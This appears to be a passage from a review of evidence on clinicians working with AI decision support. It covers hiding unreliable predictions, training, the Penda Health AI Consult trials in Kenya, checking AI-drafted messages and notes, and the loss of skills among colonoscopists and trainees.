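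Brown and colleagues examined that question in a computer simulation, using emergency department records from two US hospitals. In one task, the AI predicted which patients would die or need intensive care. In the other, it predicted which patients would return within 30 days. The auditors looked for predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, and a set of rules determined whether a simulated clinician would change them:

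- She always accepted a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint.
- For other patients, she accepted it 20% of the time.
- She changed her decision only if the AI considered the patient sicker than she did.

When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the combination with suppression did better than the clinicians alone and was at least as fair to different groups of patients. When the clinicians were more accurate, their own decisions were fairer or about equally fair.

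No clinicians took part, so the results depend on the simulation's rules. The first rule is optimistic, because doctors in the CLOT trial followed only about a quarter of the recommendations they received. Under the third rule, simulated clinicians never accepted false reassurance, so the simulation could not show whether suppression prevents it. Brown and colleagues present their method as a way to screen ideas before running an expensive trial.

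Whether suppression beats showing everything depends on how many good predictions the auditor hides along with the bad ones. Take a clinician who accepts 60% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice, and an auditor that hides 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Using the earlier examples of an AI that is right in 80 or 95 of 100 cases:

| | AI right in 80 cases | AI right in 95 cases |
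|---|---|---|
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 2 |
| Right answers saved by hiding wrong advice | 10 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 2.8 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 27 |
| Right answers lost by hiding right advice | 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 27 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Net effect | +1.6 | −1.1 |

The same auditor that helps with the weaker AI does harm with the stronger one, because a very accurate AI makes few errors for the auditor to hide. An auditor would have to become more selective about what it hides as the AI improved.

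Clinicians may also misinterpret missing advice. If a program that normally marks tumours shows nothing, a radiologist could reasonably assume it found none, when the auditor had hidden an uncertain result. The display could say that no reliable prediction is available, but this is itself a confidence signal and might affect how she reads the image. Brown and colleagues call for research on how hidden predictions would affect clinicians' trust and thinking. They also warn that an auditor might hide predictions for some groups of patients more often than for others.

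### Training and feedback

Training could improve decisions with any display if it taught clinicians when a system tends to fail. Strong and colleagues report that the benefits of AI depended on training, a suitable task, a good fit with clinicians' workflow and well-calibrated trust. But studies can report that training is important without having compared trained and untrained clinicians.

There is little direct evidence on whether teaching clinicians about AI helps them use it better, and what exists is not very encouraging. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it. In another, clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated its advice as more useful but made worse decisions. A third study found no effect of AI knowledge on performance. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of earlier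 reviews, found four reviews that recommended education or training. It notes that the reviews generally offered remedies as recommendations or design principles and did not bring together tests of whether those remedies worked.

The content of the training may be the problem. A course on how language models work and why they produce false information gives a physician a general reason for caution, which applies equally to right and wrong advice. She would probably learn more from twenty cases that the hospital's own software got wrong, mixed with cases it got right, because she could look for what the errors have in common. Researchers could test this hypothesis fairly cheaply by randomly assigning clinicians to either kind of training and giving both groups the same new cases.

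Feedback would let clinicians continue that learning at work. A hospital could tell each clinician how often she overrode the AI and how often she turned out to be right. None of the 45 studies in Jackson's review gave clinicians feedback on their performance with AI, and the review recommends research on it. The comparison by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback might help people combine their judgement with an AI's, but the experiments they compared had not randomly assigned feedback.

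Feedback on an individual clinician's overrides would be imprecise. Suppose a radiologist overrides the AI 20 times in a few months and is right 8 times. Her true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, so the figure would not show whether she should override less often. The hospital would have to collect results for longer or combine those of several colleagues. It would also need to know the correct answers, which it is more likely to have for patients who had a biopsy or returned ill than for those who went home and did not return.

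Feedback only on the AI's errors could also do harm by making clinicians reject good advice. They would also need feedback on the cases where they wrongly overruled the AI.

Few studies of clinicians have tested any of these features, and hardly any have reported right and wrong advice separately:

| Feature | Direction of the evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the clinician commits to an answer | Equal or better average accuracy; possibly more harm when the AI is wrong | 4 experiments and Liu's meta-analysis |
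| Chatbot that compares both opinions | Better scores than without AI; no test against the same chatbot without the comparison | 1 trial |
| Descriptions instead of instructions | Less influence from a biased model, and probably from an unbiased one | 1 experiment, plus 1 study of attitudes to assertive advice |
| Confidence signals | Mostly better performance; some harm when the AI appears very certain | 3 |
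| Withholding unreliable advice | Promising, but the effect on real teams of clinician and AI is unknown | 1 study with clinicians, 1 simulation |
| Training or knowledge of AI | No effect on trust; no effect or a harmful one on performance | 3 |
| Feedback on the clinician's performance with AI | Untested | None of Jackson's 45 |

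## Use in routine care and change over time

Researchers tested most of these design features in experiments, and only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real care. Clinicians could use AI differently in a busy clinic than in an experiment.

### Why experimental results may not carry over

Software in routine use is usually wrong less often than the simulated systems in experiments, and clinicians see its output for months, often for patients with the same few complaints. Over that time they could learn where the software fails, or they could get into the habit of accepting its output.

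They also have less time. Physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues spent about nine minutes on a typical written case. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a median consultation of 11 minutes at a chain of Kenyan clinics. In that time, the clinician also had to question and examine the patient, write the notes and explain the treatment.

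Mistakes in a clinic can also injure patients and expose clinicians to blame. This may make clinicians check AI advice more carefully or make them more reluctant to overrule it.

Some of these differences raise the hospital figure relative to the laboratory figure and others lower it, so there is no simple way to convert one into the other. Clinicians may also follow little of the advice. In the CLOT trial, doctors rejected about three-quarters of the recommendations.

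Some benefits seen in experiments carry over to routine care. Experiments on cancer images suggested that radiologists find more cancers with AI, and the full results of the Swedish MASAI trial support this. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the final analysis of 105,934 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), while the reading workload fell by 44%.

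### Acceptance over months and years

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, grouped 67 papers published between 2007 and January 2024 by how long a hospital had been using its system. The table shows the number of papers for each period and some of what clinicians reported. One paper covers two periods, so it appears twice.

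| Time since introduction | Papers | Of these, on learned systems | What clinicians reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 28 | 7 | Systems that were hard to see into, too few instructions, slower work |
| 7 to 12 months | 13 | 3 | Doubts about the data behind the advice, delays in care, new errors caused by the system |
| 1 to 2 years | 10 | 1 | Continuing problems with workflow and with links to other software |
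| 2 to 5 years | 6 | 0 | Weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two conflicted |
| Over 5 years | 11 | 2 | Ways of working around the system's limitations |

Clinicians seem to notice certain problems only after some months of use. Complaints about inaccurate input data were rare in the first six months and became more common around the time clinicians said they understood the system better. In one study of software for prescribing chemotherapy, staff became more watchful of its automated behaviour as they used it more. Newton and colleagues conclude that experience may help clinicians take a system's limits into account, which would ease concerns about automation bias.

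The evidence for this is thin. The review compares different systems in different hospitals, and none of the studies was designed to follow the same clinicians over time. Hospitals are also unlikely to keep a system for five years if staff strongly dislike it, so the late studies probably describe the more successful systems. About half of the studies used surveys, and only 19% analysed data from the system itself.

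The review has even less evidence on AI. Forty-five of the 67 papers concern systems based on rules, guidelines or fixed algorithms, and only 13 concern learned systems. Two describe a mixture, and seven don't give enough detail to tell. Ten of the 13 papers on learned systems cover the first year of use. The only two that go beyond two years describe the same blood transfusion advice tool. All the studies in which clinicians weighed advice against their own judgement after two to five years concerned rule-based systems.

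Some findings probably apply to both rule-based and learned systems, since an alert that interrupts at the wrong moment is annoying however the software produced it. Findings about how doctors learn a system's weaknesses are less likely to apply to both. If a rule triggers a warning for every patient over 75, doctors can work out when to ignore it. But a learned system's errors may follow no pattern that doctors can see, and the errors can change when the developer updates the model.

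Developers often try to prevent such problems by involving clinicians in the design. In an earlier review, *Does Involving Clinicians in Decision Support Development Facilitate System Use Over Time?* (2023), the same team, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, looked for evidence that this works. They found 23 studies of systems that clinicians had helped develop, but none compared involvement with no involvement, or one form of involvement with another. Only four reported how often clinicians had taken part.

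Users in ten of the 23 studies found the system easy to use, mostly within the first year. But clinicians also reported poor fit with their work and irrelevant recommendations, both soon after introduction and years later. The review could not determine whether involving clinicians in design had helped. Involving them is still sensible because they know things about their work that developers don't. However, a hospital shouldn't treat a vendor's statement that doctors helped design a product as evidence that its own doctors will keep using it.

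### An assistant that interrupts

The most detailed evidence on a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's assistant, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit.

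The officer doesn't have to ask for advice. Each time she finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything written so far to the model, along with local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** appears as a tick and means that the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
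- **Red** appears as a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before she can continue. She can then change her decision or leave it as it is.

The officer writes down her own decision before seeing the advice, and the software interrupts only when the model rates the problem as serious.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda loosened the threshold. The tool became too slow to be useful when many officers used it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.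 An experiment with written cases would have revealed few of these problems.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with the tool (57 clinicians) or without it (49). They saw almost 40,000 patients. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The last two columns of the table show the error rates that the published figures imply for the main period.

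| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

All four reductions in the main period were statistically significant, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

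Clinicians ignored many of the alerts at first. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final rating of some part of the record was red. The software ran invisibly for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. In the first weeks it was 35% to 40% in both, which suggests that the alerts hardly changed what clinicians did. Managers then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

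Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that a hospital must actively encourage use. That is plausible, but engineers had sped up the software during the first month, so clinicians in the main period had both coaching and a faster tool. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. The study therefore can't show how much the coaching contributed.

The left-in-red rate is also a risky target, because it rewards clinicians for agreeing with the AI rather than for making correct decisions. Physicians did find treatment errors more often in visits whose treatment plan stayed red (68%) than in those that ended green (34%). But a clinician who clears every red alert can still make many mistakes, and if her manager judges her by the number left, she will also clear alerts that are wrong.

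The study's main weakness is that the physicians rated the notes and never saw the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The raters also agreed only modestly with each other about whether a visit contained an error. Follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

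*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Patients also had laboratory tests for common conditions. This gave researchers a standard that didn't depend on how well the health workers wrote their notes.

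### Better decisions on paper, similar outcomes

A trial of AI Consult's effect on patients followed almost immediately. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant.

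The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the tool. The results can differ in this way because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At another, the figures were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages are misleading and the adjustment is needed, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution. Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible.

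Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this result in its headline, but it is again based on ratings of notes. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure.

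Better-rated decisions may not have led to measurably better outcomes for several reasons. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others fail to recover for reasons no clinician controls. Treatment failed in only 2% of patients, so even a trial of this size can miss a useful effect. Two weeks of follow-up is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri who credits the tool with a diagnosis in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Missing a diagnosis like this might not count as a treatment failure until long after the trial's follow-up had ended.

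The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so any officers in the control group who had used the tool in that study could have kept what they learned.

Another reason is that officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

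Most of these unjustified responses must have been under-reliance. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to good advice, presumably because officers left some or all of it undone. This is nearly the opposite of the experiments in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses. A better model wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because more than 90% of the advice was already sound.

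The experts judged the cases without patients waiting. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't write down, and an alert with three suggestions makes partial acceptance more likely. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the tool. The review also covered only red alerts, so it doesn't show how often officers missed a problem because the model had shown a green tick.

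### Checking and signing AI text

With drafting tools, the AI writes first and the clinician checks, which reverses the order used in Kenya. The tools worked this way in all 11 studies of documentation and administration in Strong and colleagues' review. Only three of these studies measured time or speed objectively, and in a fourth, clinicians reported whether they felt they had saved time. Such measures can leave out work the tool creates. Across their whole review, Strong and colleagues found that staff who work with AI have to verify its output, sort out disagreements and false alarms, record their reasons, and explain the system to colleagues and patients.

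AI-drafted replies to patients' messages often save little time once someone has checked them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. An analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), suggests that drafts can add work because they miss the clinical context.

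Clinicians may also keep very little of a draft. In a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 529 of them (58%) but kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227 (25%). A hospital that counted every message started from a draft would therefore report more than twice as much use as one that counted only messages that kept more than a tenth of the text.

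Clinicians who edit an AI draft heavily have read it, but they may still miss errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to test whether physicians catch them. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply that still contained an error. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, so a typical error got past about two-thirds to three-quarters of the physicians.

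The number of faulty messages that reach patients depends on how often the drafts are wrong:

*faulty messages sent = messages answered from a draft × share of drafts with an error × share of errors missed*

If a doctor answers 20 messages a day from AI drafts, 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and she misses 70% of those errors, she will send about one faulty reply every three or four working days. The 2% is only an example. The 70% comes from a small simulation in which more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong and no real patients were waiting for replies, so it may not hold in practice.

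Other evidence suggests that checking can work well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The contrast with Biro's result may be partly because some errors are easier to notice than others. A misheard word often makes a sentence absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where an AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. The same scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. That sentence reads like an ordinary medical instruction, so a tired doctor could easily sign it.

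Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the doctor has to remember what the patient said. They are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found omissions in the output of all of them.

*From authoring to editing* points out that hospitals relying on clinicians to check AI notes assume that clinicians are good at finding errors and that they actually look for them. The paper argues that published studies of AI scribes address neither assumption, because they mostly measure time and workload. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and she would have little choice but to skim if her schedule assumed she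 had saved that time.

Studies that look for errors often rely on the clinicians who use the scribe to find them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them (4.7%). Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe if someone checked every note, and the safety data came from their own audits of random notes. A doctor who misses an error when signing a note can miss it again in an audit. Independent reviewers could compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, which would show the errors in the drafts and the share that clinicians missed.

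### Losing skills, or never learning them

Clinicians who get used to having AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

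AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In a study of several centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. At the lower rate, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined without AI.

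This study was observational, so doctors may have used the software for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas. The remaining patients would then have had fewer adenomas to find, and the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Changes in staff or workload could have had a similar effect. The simple before-and-after comparison also lacked a group of doctors who never received AI, which would have helped to rule out general changes over time.

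The fall may also be real but not a lasting loss of skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot might search less actively when the box is missing, and recover after a few days without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs further study because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison, which seems right. The result is a good reason to measure unassisted performance, but it can't reliably predict how much skill other clinicians will lose.

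Even if AI caused the entire fall, patients could be better off overall. If AI raises the detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the trials, and exposure to AI lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, the average rate rises when doctors use AI in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. The loss would matter most in a hospital that uses AI for few patients, or when the software fails and doctors have not kept up their skill at working without it.

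The Kenyan data contain a hint of the opposite effect. At the start of the first study, the model's first verdict on at least one part of the record was red in 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the rate for clinicians without the tool stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may partly have learned how to write notes that avoided a red verdict, and the study didn't test whether the improvement would last without the tool. Software that criticises a clinician's decision after she makes it gives her practice and feedback, whereas software that draws a box on a screen does part of the searching for her. That difference could well affect skill, though neither study tested it.

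Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, give the example of a resident planning an operation on a complex fracture. If software classifies the fracture and proposes how to fix it before the resident has thought about the case, the resident may become good at checking plans without learning to make them. An experienced surgeon can compare the same proposal with years of earlier cases.

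The two surgeons recommend regular "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees diagnose and plan treatment alone, then see the AI's answer and explain where it might be wrong. They compare this with aviation, where regulators expect pilots to keep practising manual flight. Their article is an editorial and does not test the idea. Agweyu and colleagues also call for research on which designs preserve skills. Strong and colleagues found that hardly any of their 140 studies mentioned loss of skills, and none systematically followed clinicians to measure it.

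A hospital could measure how each clinician's performance without AI changes over time by switching the AI off for a few randomly chosen sessions each month. The main doubt about the colonoscopy result is that doctors may have reserved the software for particular patients, and choosing sessions at random would prevent this. Patients in those sessions would miss any benefit the AI provides, so the hospital would need to keep the sessions few and get ethical approval.
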